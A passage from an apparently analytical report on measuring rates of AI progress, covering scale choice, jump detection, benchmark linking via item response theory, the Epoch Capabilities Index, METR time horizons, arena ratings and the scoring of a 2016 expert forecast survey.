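Using the ranks themselves would be worse. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of a company with a much better model that it hasn't released. Releasing that model directly would raise the top rank by one, while releasing a hundred small upgrades that end at the same model would raise it by a hundred in the same time.

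### Scales with units

A rate requires a scale on which one unit represents the same amount at every point. The Celsius scale meets this condition, but saying "twice as hot" also requires a true zero, which the Kelvin scale has. Bits, percentage points of human error and the factor of compute saved are three measures from 2014 to 2018 that have such units. The raw Inception Score doesn't, but its logarithm does because it can be expressed in bits.

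A scale can have a unit without measuring usefulness. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that odds of 1,000 to 1 of winning a programming contest don't make a model a thousand times better at programming. Fogelson and colleagues describe two engineers who use the same coding program. One checks the program's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, where accuracy can't improve beyond 100%. The other wants it to handle the longest possible task, and task length has no upper limit. The two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether progress is slowing.

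### One jump, four sizes

The ImageNet Inception Scores show how much the choice of scale can matter. Suppose we date AC-GAN's 28.5 to October 2016, when Odena and colleagues published the method. SAGAN reached 52.52 in May 2018, 19 months later, which is a pace of 15.2 points a year. BigGAN reached 166.3 in September 2018, a further gain of 113.8 points. At the earlier pace that would have taken $113.8/15.2 = 7.5$ years. On the logarithmic scale the same jump is worth

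$$\frac{\ln(166.3/52.52)}{\ln(28.5^{-1} \times 52.52)\,/\,1.58} = \frac{1.153}{0.386} = 3.0 \text{ years}$$

| Scale | BigGAN's sampling | Gain in first 19 months | Gain in last 4 months | Years of earlier progress | Multiple of earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Truncated | 24.0 points | 113.8 points | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Raw score | Not truncated | 24.0 points | 46.3 points | 3.1 | 9.2 |
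| Logarithm | Truncated | 0.88 bits | 1.66 bits | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Logarithm | Not truncated | 0.88 bits | 0.91 bits | 1.6 | 4.9 |

The largest answer is 4.6 times the smallest, although every row uses the same models and dates. This range comes from the choice of scale and sampling, not from noise in the scores, so running the models again would not narrow it. A claim that BigGAN was "seven years ahead" is therefore incomplete unless it states the scale and sampling used. The last row is the fairest of the four because it uses a scale with a unit and compares BigGAN without truncation to SAGAN.

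In all four rows BigGAN is well ahead of the earlier pace, but that conclusion depends on the starting date. The score of 28.5 actually dates from 2018, when Miyato and Koyama reran AC-GAN with their own residual network and spectral normalisation, a technique new that year. A single model built with 2016 methods would probably have scored lower, which would make the gain up to SAGAN larger and BigGAN's lead over the trend smaller.

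If the series starts instead with the actual record of February 2018, 36.8, the first interval shrinks to three months, and BigGAN's jump equals between 0.4 and 1.8 years of earlier progress. The jump took four months, so by the lowest estimate, about five months, BigGAN was barely ahead of the trend.

Whether the FID's improvement sped up or slowed down depends on whether it is measured in points or as a percentage. The FID fell from 27.62 to 18.65 in three months, then to 8.7 for the untruncated BigGAN in the next four. The fall slowed from 3.0 points a month to 2.5, but as a percentage it sped up from about 12% a month to 17%.

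### Years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out detailed rules for this kind of calculation. AI Impacts, a research group, wanted to know how often technologies jump ahead of their past trends, as a guide to whether AI might do so. It measures a jump from score $s_{n-1}$ to $s_n$ as

$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{s_n - s_{n-1}}{r} - (t_n - t_{n-1})$$

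where $r$ is the earlier rate per year and $t$ is the date. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The 200 units of progress are worth 100 years, and subtracting the five that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a long standstill followed by exactly the progress expected over that time doesn't count as a jump.

Choosing $r$ is harder. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier points and treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. Curves that don't bend upwards count as linear, and ambiguous ones usually count as exponential. The rate is the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen period, not the slope of a fitted line. After one unusually fast step, AI Impacts keeps the old rate, but after two in a row it starts a new, faster trend.

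By these rules, the original BigGAN is a jump of 2.7 years with truncation and 1.3 without, if AC-GAN keeps its 2016 date. The record of 36.8 makes the earlier curve bend upwards, which favours an exponential trend, but it doesn't affect the rate because it is neither the first point nor the last. Even the 7.2-year jump on the raw scale with truncation is well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a "substantial" jump.

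That threshold suits histories that go back decades or centuries better than a 19-month record. A figure of 7.5 years requires extrapolating the earlier trend to almost five times its own length. For this reason AI Impacts also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend, and two or three earlier points can hardly establish a trend.

The same problem affects AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, its error rate of 16.4% was a jump of three years' progress on the raw scale, four on a logarithmic scale and six on the inverse of the error rate. The competition had existed for only two years, so its results could not show which curve was right. The researchers preferred the last two scales because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting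 it from 2% to 1%.

Even with a long history, the number of jumps found can still depend on the trend chosen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped more than ten years ahead of linear or exponential trends eleven times between 1637 and 1876. It found no such jumps relative to a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. A civilian ship, the *Great Eastern*, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

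In the investigation, researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years across 38 trends but judged only 20 of them robust. They had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these counts overstate how common jumps are in technology generally.

### Which models and which dates

A series of records can rise faster than a series of averages because each record is the best of everything tried so far. Going from 5 models to 50 would raise the expected record by about one standard deviation even if methods did not improve, just as running one model more times would raise its expected best score. Averages can mislead too, because they fall when researchers publish many small, cheap models.

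The gap between the best models and cheaper ones also depends on the scale. Fogelson and colleagues consider two developers whose effective compute, which includes the benefit of better methods and hardware, grows as $b^t$ and $a^t$, with $b > a$. On a score with a maximum, both approach a limit and the gap eventually closes. On a scale that rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap is $t\ln(b/a)$ and keeps widening. A scale that rises with $\ln\ln C$, where $C$ is effective compute, falls between these cases. The gap there stays at $\ln(\ln b/\ln a)$, or 0.69 if one developer's compute quadruples each year and the other's doubles. Cheap models may therefore appear to be catching up only because their scores are percentages. Over a short period they can instead appear to fall further behind, since gaps on a bounded score widen before they close.

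Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares each series in four ways to check whether the results depend on the choice of models. One keeps only models that beat every earlier one, and another keeps only the main numbered releases of three companies. The other two give the best score available on each day, either holding it flat until the next record or drawing straight lines between records. The straight lines keep several small releases in one month from looking like faster progress.

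Dates matter most when intervals are short. If SAGAN had been ready a month before its publication, the 19-month interval from AC-GAN would shrink by about 5%, but the three-month interval from the previous record would shrink by a third, raising the measured pace by half. Revised papers are also easy to misdate. Brock and colleagues first published the BigGAN paper in September 2018 but added BigGAN-deep in a later revision. Using BigGAN-deep's untruncated score of 124.5 for September 2018, instead of the original model's 98.8, would make progress up to that date look much faster.

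The same choices affect current proposals for regulating AI companies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose an alarm for when a company's progress has run at five times its earlier rate for at least three months. They measure progress on a capability index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks, and calculate

$$\frac{r_n}{r_0} = \frac{(C_n - C_{n-k})/(t_n - t_{n-k})}{r_0}$$

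where $C$ is a model's index score, $t$ is its date, $k$ is how many models back the comparison goes, and $r_0$ is the rate over a fixed earlier period.

For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, they compare its score of 161 with the 145 of a model released 134 days earlier. The gain is equivalent to 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4. Using the immediate predecessor, which scored 152 and was released 61 days earlier, raises the ratio to 3.29. Both ratios are below five, but the choice of reference model changes the result by almost a quarter.

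Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date models by when they became available inside the company, since a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold. They also insist on a fixed baseline, because if the baseline rose with recent results, progress could accelerate continuously without ever crossing the threshold. AI Impacts, by contrast, reconsiders the trend at each point, which suits its purpose of measuring how surprising each advance was at the time.

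### Ceilings

In the chess example, the win rate's growth slowed only because the rate can't exceed 100%. Converting each win rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, turns it back into the logarithm of strength, which shows the steady progress again. Researchers use the same conversion for benchmark scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a paper on predicting unmeasured scores, describes it as one way to spread out results near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

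But a perfect score has infinite log-odds, so researchers must replace it with a slightly lower one. When a model improves from 95% to 100%, its log-odds rise by 4.0 if they replace 100% with 99.9%, and by 2.3 if they use 99.5%. This arbitrary choice can determine the size of the latest and most interesting step in a series. The real limits of a test may also differ from 0% and 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that errors in the answer key can hold scores below 100%, while guessing gives about 25% on questions with four options.

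Small gains near the ceiling can still have large effects. In an example Fogelson and colleagues use, a task consists of $n$ independent steps and a model fails each with probability $\epsilon$. The longest task it completes half the time has

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

steps. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% raises accuracy per step by only half a point but doubles the length of the task from 69 steps to 138.

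Converting scores to a different scale can't recover information missing from the test results. Raters were already close to guessing on StyleGAN's small faces, so that test can't show how much StyleGAN improved on Progressive GAN, whatever scale is used.

### Testing for a change of pace

A test for acceleration usually compares one straight line through all the points with a line that bends at some date. The bent line always fits at least as well, so the test needs a penalty for its extra freedom. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, which is lower for a better model:

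$$\text{BIC} = N\ln(\text{RSS}/N) + k\ln N$$

Here $N$ is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and $k$ is the number of adjustable quantities. The bend adds two adjustable quantities, a second slope and a date. The test favors the bent line if the bend cuts the squared error by more than 26% with 20 points, or more than 41% with 8 points. The test fails with very few points. A bent line passes exactly through the four ImageNet scores of 28.5, 36.8, 52.52 and 166.3, so the perfect fit is no evidence that progress sped up.

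A simple calculation gives an idea of how many points are enough. Suppose records arrive at regular intervals and normally add a gain $g$ each, until the pace doubles and they add $2g$. Their scatter around the trend has standard deviation $\sigma$. A line fitted to $n$ evenly spaced points has a slope with variance $12\sigma^2/(n(n^2-1))$, so the difference between the slopes of two such lines, one before the change and one after, has twice that variance. To detect the doubling 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, $g$ must be at least 2.8 standard errors, which requires

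$$n(n^2-1) \;\geq\; 24 \times 2.8^2 \times (\sigma/g)^2 \;\approx\; 188\,(\sigma/g)^2$$

| Scatter compared with a normal gain | Records needed before the change | Records needed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Equal | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Twice as large | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If scatter equals a normal gain and a new record is set every four months, the six later records span 20 months. The ImageNet series has four points, and only BigGAN's comes after the supposed change. Real series need more points than the table shows, because the calculation assumes that the date of the change and the amount of scatter are known. Errors in a record series also persist, since a lucky score remains the record until another model beats it.

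An acceleration can be detected sooner, but with more false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated many models and benchmarks, fitted a line with one bend to the best models, and raised an alarm when the slope after the bend was sufficiently steeper than the slope before it. With moderate noise, this test detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. But in simulations without any acceleration, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If one series in ten doubled its pace and the test caught every case, fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be genuine. Noise mattered more than the size of the acceleration. Increasing the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long.

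On real data, the method gave a 1.95-fold increase in pace in 2024, just short of its twofold threshold. Here too, the size of the increase depends on the measure. Epoch AI reported that progress accelerated in 2024 by 90% on its capability index and by 40% on another scale.

Another approach is to test how well different curves predict results they weren't fitted to. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series and measured their errors over the following six months. It then added one more result and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing individual points or short stretches changed which curve came out best.

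On three of the four measures, curves with some form of acceleration predicted best, but several did about equally well, so the test couldn't determine a precise rate. On the fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks, a single straight line predicted best, but that series had only about a year of data from before the suspected change, too little for the test to rule out an acceleration.

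## Measuring progress across tests that wear out

To compare models over several years, researchers need a test that still separates the weakest from the strongest, but most benchmarks don't last that long. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the limit that better models no longer score noticeably higher. Human ratings of generated handwritten digits reached that point by mid-2016, and ratings of small generated faces reached it by the end of 2018. Contextual AI reports in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023) that models saturated GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, within a year, and its replacement, SuperGLUE, even faster.

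Researchers then introduce a harder benchmark, whose scores don't continue the old series. A widely reproduced chart compares benchmarks by rescaling each score $X$ to $(X - H)/|S - H|$, where $H$ is the human score and $S$ is the best score when the benchmark came out. Every line then starts at −1, and 0 is human level. If the best score at release was 60 and people score 90, a model that scores 85 is plotted at −0.17.

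The steepness of such a line is a poor measure of speed. If a benchmark starts at 87 and people score 90, a gain of only three points covers the whole distance. Contextual AI also found slightly flatter lines for some later benchmarks, which it links to researchers having begun to give models few or no worked examples. Nor does one benchmark's line predict another's. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody could have predicted from speech recognition scores up to 2013 that reading comprehension scores would rise rapidly after 2016. By 2018 models had passed the human score on one reading benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

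### Linking benchmarks through shared models

A model that has taken two tests provides a link between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses many such links to place models and benchmarks on one scale. Its formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is large when the questions are all about equally hard, because scores then rise from low to high over a narrow range of capability. Examiners use almost the same formula to test people, which they call item response theory, but they apply it to single questions instead of average scores.

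Suppose three models have taken two tests, and the old and new models have no test in common.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | – | 73% |

Converting a score to log-odds undoes $\sigma$ and gives $\alpha(C - D)$. The four scores become −1, 2, −2 and 1. If the easy test has a difficulty of 0 and both slopes are 1, the old model has a capability of −1 and the middle model has a capability of 2. The middle model's log-odds on the hard test are −2, so that test has a difficulty of 4. The new model's log-odds on the same test are 1, so it has a capability of 5, which is 6 units above the old model's.

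That answer depends on the assumed slope of the hard test. With a slope of 2, the same scores put the hard test at 3 and the new model at 3.5. If the models came out a year apart, progress was a steady 3 units a year with a slope of 1, but fell from 3 to 1.5 with a slope of 2. Another shared result could show which slope is right, but only if the two slopes predict clearly different scores. The old model would score below 1% on the hard test either way. The new model would score 99.3% on the easy test if the hard test's slope is 1 and 97.1% if it is 2, but a few errors in the answer key could hide that difference.

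The real fit uses 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, with at least four scores per model. The researchers choose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes, so the researchers must also fix a zero and a unit. They do this by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

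The fit uses neither dates nor training compute, so nothing forces capability to rise smoothly. It still rises roughly in a straight line, at 0.55 units a year for the best models (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 2.65. On WinoGrande alone, the formula gives them 83% and 93%, so a nearly saturated test would show more than two years of progress as a gain of ten points.

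To give the units a practical meaning, the researchers compared them with time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Their fitted conversion, in minutes, is

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{\,3.69C - 4.58}$$

It explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, while single benchmarks with enough data explain a median of 62%. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 180 minutes, compared with 137 when measured directly. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by $e^{3.69 \times 0.55} = 7.6$ each year, so the horizon doubles about every four months. The paper's main text gives five months, which corresponds to the slow end of the interval, 0.45 units a year.

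### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this method to continuously updated data and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is about 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

The near-doubling of pace in 2024 comes from Epoch AI's analysis of the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for a bend in the line and found the best fit at 8 April 2024, with a pace of 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 after. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. A bent line did better than a straight one in about 80% of resampled datasets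 on the stricter of two tests. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and to other models. The best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, and the best other models gained 6. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the other models' pace. The acceleration therefore looks like a jump followed by a steeper climb. The earlier analysis could not show a jump because it required its two segments to meet. This may be why it placed the bend five months before reasoning models appeared.

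Claude Fable 5 held the record in the September data, at 162. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174, passing GPT-6 Astra's 169. A few days later, Epoch AI placed GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2. The September trend line passes through 168 in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The new record is at the upper edge of that interval, but two records in a few months are too few to establish a new pace.

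The evidence on whether the pace has changed again comes partly from models the public can't use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate is that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the rate. Results from recent internal models on the same index make that explanation much less plausible.

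### One number for many abilities

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model. That number accounts for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the remaining variation is systematic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows that Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark, while several do worse than predicted on a benchmark for identifying where photographs were taken. Gemini models do well on the photographs. The paper also cites an analysis whose author found a second dimension in the same scores and called it "Claudiness". This dimension is high for models that program well but are weak at vision and mathematics.

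If abilities improve at different speeds, the index's pace depends on which ones it samples. It probably gives too much weight to mathematics and reasoning, and Epoch AI warned in its April 2026 report on acceleration that the finding might not extend beyond programming and mathematics. The weights are also partly accidental, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would almost double its influence on the fit without changing the questions.

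The choice of models matters as much as the choice of tests. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the index to measure how far the models evaluated in academic studies trailed the best model then available. The gap in the median study was 10.45 points, or about nine months at the current pace, and it grew by about four points a year. A series compiled from such studies would therefore understate progress at the frontier by about four points a year.

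### Time horizons

METR's scale replaces estimated difficulty with a quantity that researchers can measure, the time a skilled person needs for a task. For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ the model's horizon, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

This is the benchmark formula again, with $\ln h$ as capability and $\ln t$ as difficulty. The original study combined three sets of tasks because no single set was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. According to Second Thoughts, one set contains 66 short steps in software work that take people 1 to 30 seconds, and another contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

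A model's horizon depends on the choice of a 50% success threshold. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, so that $\beta = 1$. It would succeed 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks and 99% of the time on 36-second tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Both points limit what a 16-hour horizon means, but the choice of threshold need not affect the measured rate of progress. As long as $\beta$ stays the same, the 80% and 99% horizons double as often as the 50% horizon does.

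| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | November 2019 | 2 seconds | 0 to 8 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |

These estimates come from METR's original task set, as Epoch AI lists them. From the first row to the last, the horizon doubled about every 5.7 months. METR's 2025 study estimated a long-run doubling time of seven months, possibly falling to four in 2024. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with 3.3-fold at a seven-month doubling time. On a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, the best public models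 reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

Like benchmarks, the scale becomes less useful as models approach its upper limit. METR (2026) explains in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it had to add longer ones in a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, METR can no longer tell from the data at what task length its success rate falls to half, which is why Claude Opus 4.5's interval is far wider on the upper side. By April 2026, Lee (2026) was suggesting in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Changing the tasks can also change old results. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about nine minutes on the original tasks and four on the revised ones.

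Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and the human testers as a small, biased sample. METR itself lists several ways the tasks differ from ordinary work: a program can score every task, no task involves other AI agents, and few penalise mistakes. If these faults made every horizon three times too long, the doubling time would still be correct, because the factor of three cancels. They distort the rate only if that factor changes as models improve.

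Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it does change. On real research work inside OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The data cover only four months at one company, and employees choose which tasks to hand over. But a growing gap would mean that models are improving faster on well-specified tasks than on the messy work people want done. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's creators, also corrected several misreadings of it in METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons.

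### Ratings from head-to-head comparison

Models can also be used to test each other. Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, held tournaments between the generators and discriminators of different GANs and rated them with a chess rating system. A generator did well in a match if the discriminator mistook its images for real ones. The ratings were a useful measure of progress in a tournament among versions of one GAN saved at different points in training. The method needs neither the Inception network nor class labels, so it avoids some of the problems of the standard image scores.

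The ratings have a unit, since a given gap always means the same odds of winning. But a discriminator can react to faint patterns that people never notice, or miss a flaw that its own generator never produced. Such a tournament measures how quickly generators got better at fooling discriminators, which may differ from how quickly their pictures became more convincing to people.

In today's arenas, people judge the models. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor votes for one. LMArena does this for text, and other arenas do it for images. The arena usually converts the votes into Elo ratings. As in the earlier chess example, a lead of 241 points means winning 80% of the time.

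Easy requests can hide most of an improvement. Suppose two image models both draw the same 70% of requests perfectly, so voters choose between them at random on those, and the newer model wins 80% of votes on the rest. It wins $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 59\%$ overall, a lead of 63 rating points. Its lead would be 241 points on the difficult requests alone. As more requests become easy for every model, ratings rise more slowly even if models keep improving on the hard ones. Voters' tastes and requests also change over the years.

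A model's rating is meaningful only relative to other models' ratings. If an arena keeps the average rating at 1,000, a model's rating falls whenever stronger models join, even though the model hasn't changed. A rate of progress therefore has to be calculated from the difference between two specific models' ratings in the same fit.

### Where each scale begins

| Scale | Earliest model | Date |
|---|---|---|
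| Epoch Capabilities Index, September 2026 data | LLaMA | February 2023 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, extended for the 2024 analysis | Gopher | December 2021 |
| METR's time horizon | GPT-2 | 2019 |
| LMArena | Chatbots available at its launch | 2023 |

Only the GAN tournament covers any of the years from 2014 to 2018, and it did not continue past them. Epoch AI normally leaves out models from before 2023 because they have few benchmark scores. When it relaxed its rules, it found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020 and decided to begin with models from December 2021.

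A second difficulty with going further back is that scores at the bottom of the scale are unstable. WinoGrande's questions have two options, so guessing scores 50%, which the basic formula treats as a capability of 0 on that test. Models too weak to do better than guessing all look the same there, and they all score near zero on harder tests. The index can then shift a great deal when the benchmarks or models in the fit change, as two versions of it show.

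| Model | Index, data to December 2025 | Index, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 150.3 | 149.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.1 | 134.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 109.0 | 109.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B | 72.9 | 82.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 51.7 | 62.9 |

Models near the two fixed points barely changed score, while the weakest gained about 11 points. Another weak model in the older version, OPT-1.3B, scores 50, with an interval so wide (10 to 119) that the score is nearly useless. Extending the pre-2024 pace backwards from Gopher's 104 would put the original GPT of June 2018 at about 75, in the range where the estimates are this uncertain. METR's scale is no better for measuring GPT. A seven-month doubling time implies a horizon of about half a second, but METR's shortest tasks take people one second.

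Image generators are outside the index for the more basic reason that none of its benchmarks tests image generation. They cover answering questions, writing text or programs, and operating software. Some include pictures, but only as input, so StyleGAN and BigGAN have no scores to enter.

### Rerunning old models

Researchers could compare models from the early period with newer ones by running both on the same tests today. Some of the tests needed for text already exist. The benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* include LAMBADA, from 2016, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, TriviaQA, from 2017, and two sets of science questions from 2018. OpenAI published the trained GPT, so researchers could still test it.

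The test conditions would have to match. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained GPT further for each task, while recent models usually answer without such training. One solution is to give no model extra training and compare the probabilities that each assigns to the possible answers. Measuring bits per character on a shared text would extend the series back to the LSTMs of 2014. This measure can distinguish between weak models, and it doesn't depend on vocabulary. But any old text may be in the training data of newer models, while a new text contains names and events that couldn't have been in the training data of a 2014 model. Using both old and new texts would at least show how much the choice of text affects the results.

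The tests would also have to share enough models. As the three-model example shows, one shared model can't determine a benchmark's slope, so each test needs several that score well away from 0% and 100%. Errors add up along the chain, so if each link has an independent standard error of 3 index points, four links have a standard error of $3\sqrt{4} = 6$ points, or about nine months of progress at the pre-2024 pace.

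For images, a rating tournament with human judges would work better than a benchmark. Trained versions of Progressive GAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN are public. To allow a fair comparison, today's generators could make portraits, or photographs of the ImageNet classes that BigGAN can draw, and researchers could shrink all the images to the same size. Judges should mostly compare models from neighbouring years, because a 2014 GAN would lose every vote against a current model, and a 100% win rate wouldn't show how far apart they are. Five steps with an 80% win rate each add up to 1,204 rating points, or odds of 1,024 to 1. The sum is valid only if people judge by the same qualities throughout, but they might choose the sharper picture at one step and the more pleasing composition at the next.

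All the judging would have to happen at once, because viewers have become more familiar with generated images since 2018. The project would also have to decide whether to use the original trained networks, which show what existed at the time, or to retrain and retune a 2014 design now, which would show what its method could have achieved. The audits of GANs and LSTMs found that the retuned results can be much better.

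Even a complete bridge between tests would produce separate series for text and images. No early model links the two, because no GAN or language model of the period generated both. Researchers could fit one scale through some current models that do, but only by assuming that writing and drawing are a single ability that improved at the same rate.

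## What was forecast from this record, and what happened

People measure rates of progress partly to predict what comes next. Between 2016 and 2020, several groups made forecasts about machine-written text, synthetic speech and generated images, and enough time has passed to score many of those forecasts.

### The expert survey of 2016

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 replied, and 24 to 52 of them considered each milestone. At the time, DCGAN's images of bedrooms and PixelRNN's small photographs were recent, and WaveNet and the Transformer did not yet exist.

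Some respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years. The answers to the two questions were inconsistent. For a song good enough for the US Top 40, answers to the first question put the chance within ten years at 50%, and answers to the second put it at 27.5%, according to Levermore (2023), who scored the survey in a post on AI Impacts' website. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%, and Levermore's verdict in February 2023.

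| Milestone | Year of 50% chance | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for a simple algorithm | 2024 | Yes |
| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | No |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2026 | No |
| Imitate a particular artist in a new song | 2027 | No |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2027 | No |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | Yes |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2049 | No |

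The essay had to earn a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors. In March 2023, weeks after Levermore's verdict, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement US history exam, a high-school test that includes essays. That is good evidence that AI reached the milestone almost three years before the survey's forecast date. But the respondents who named years gave a median of seven years, or mid-2023, which was almost exactly right. So whether the experts were too cautious about essays depends on which version of the question one scores.

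For reading aloud, the standard was a recording that an expert listener can't distinguish from a voice actor's. In voice-cloning experiments in 2025, copies often passed for real voices. This puts the milestone close to its forecast date, although the experiments did not test expert listeners judging long passages. The forecast dates for songs have not arrived yet. A chart position will be weak evidence because it also depends on promotion and the performer's following.

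Levermore gave the whole survey a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The experts scored 0.21, where lower is better. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and about 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. By Levermore's estimate, they expected about nine milestones by then, and AI had reached ten.

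The experts forecast the overall pace well, but the individual milestones less well. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The experts did know something about the order, because randomly shuffling their forecasts among the milestones gives an average score of 0.27. Levermore's method also puts them at a disadvantage, since it counts a milestone as having a 10% chance until the date at which they gave it 50%. Six of the 24 milestones counted at 10% came true, mostly ones involving text, code or speech. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than expected in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

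### Forecasts about fake media

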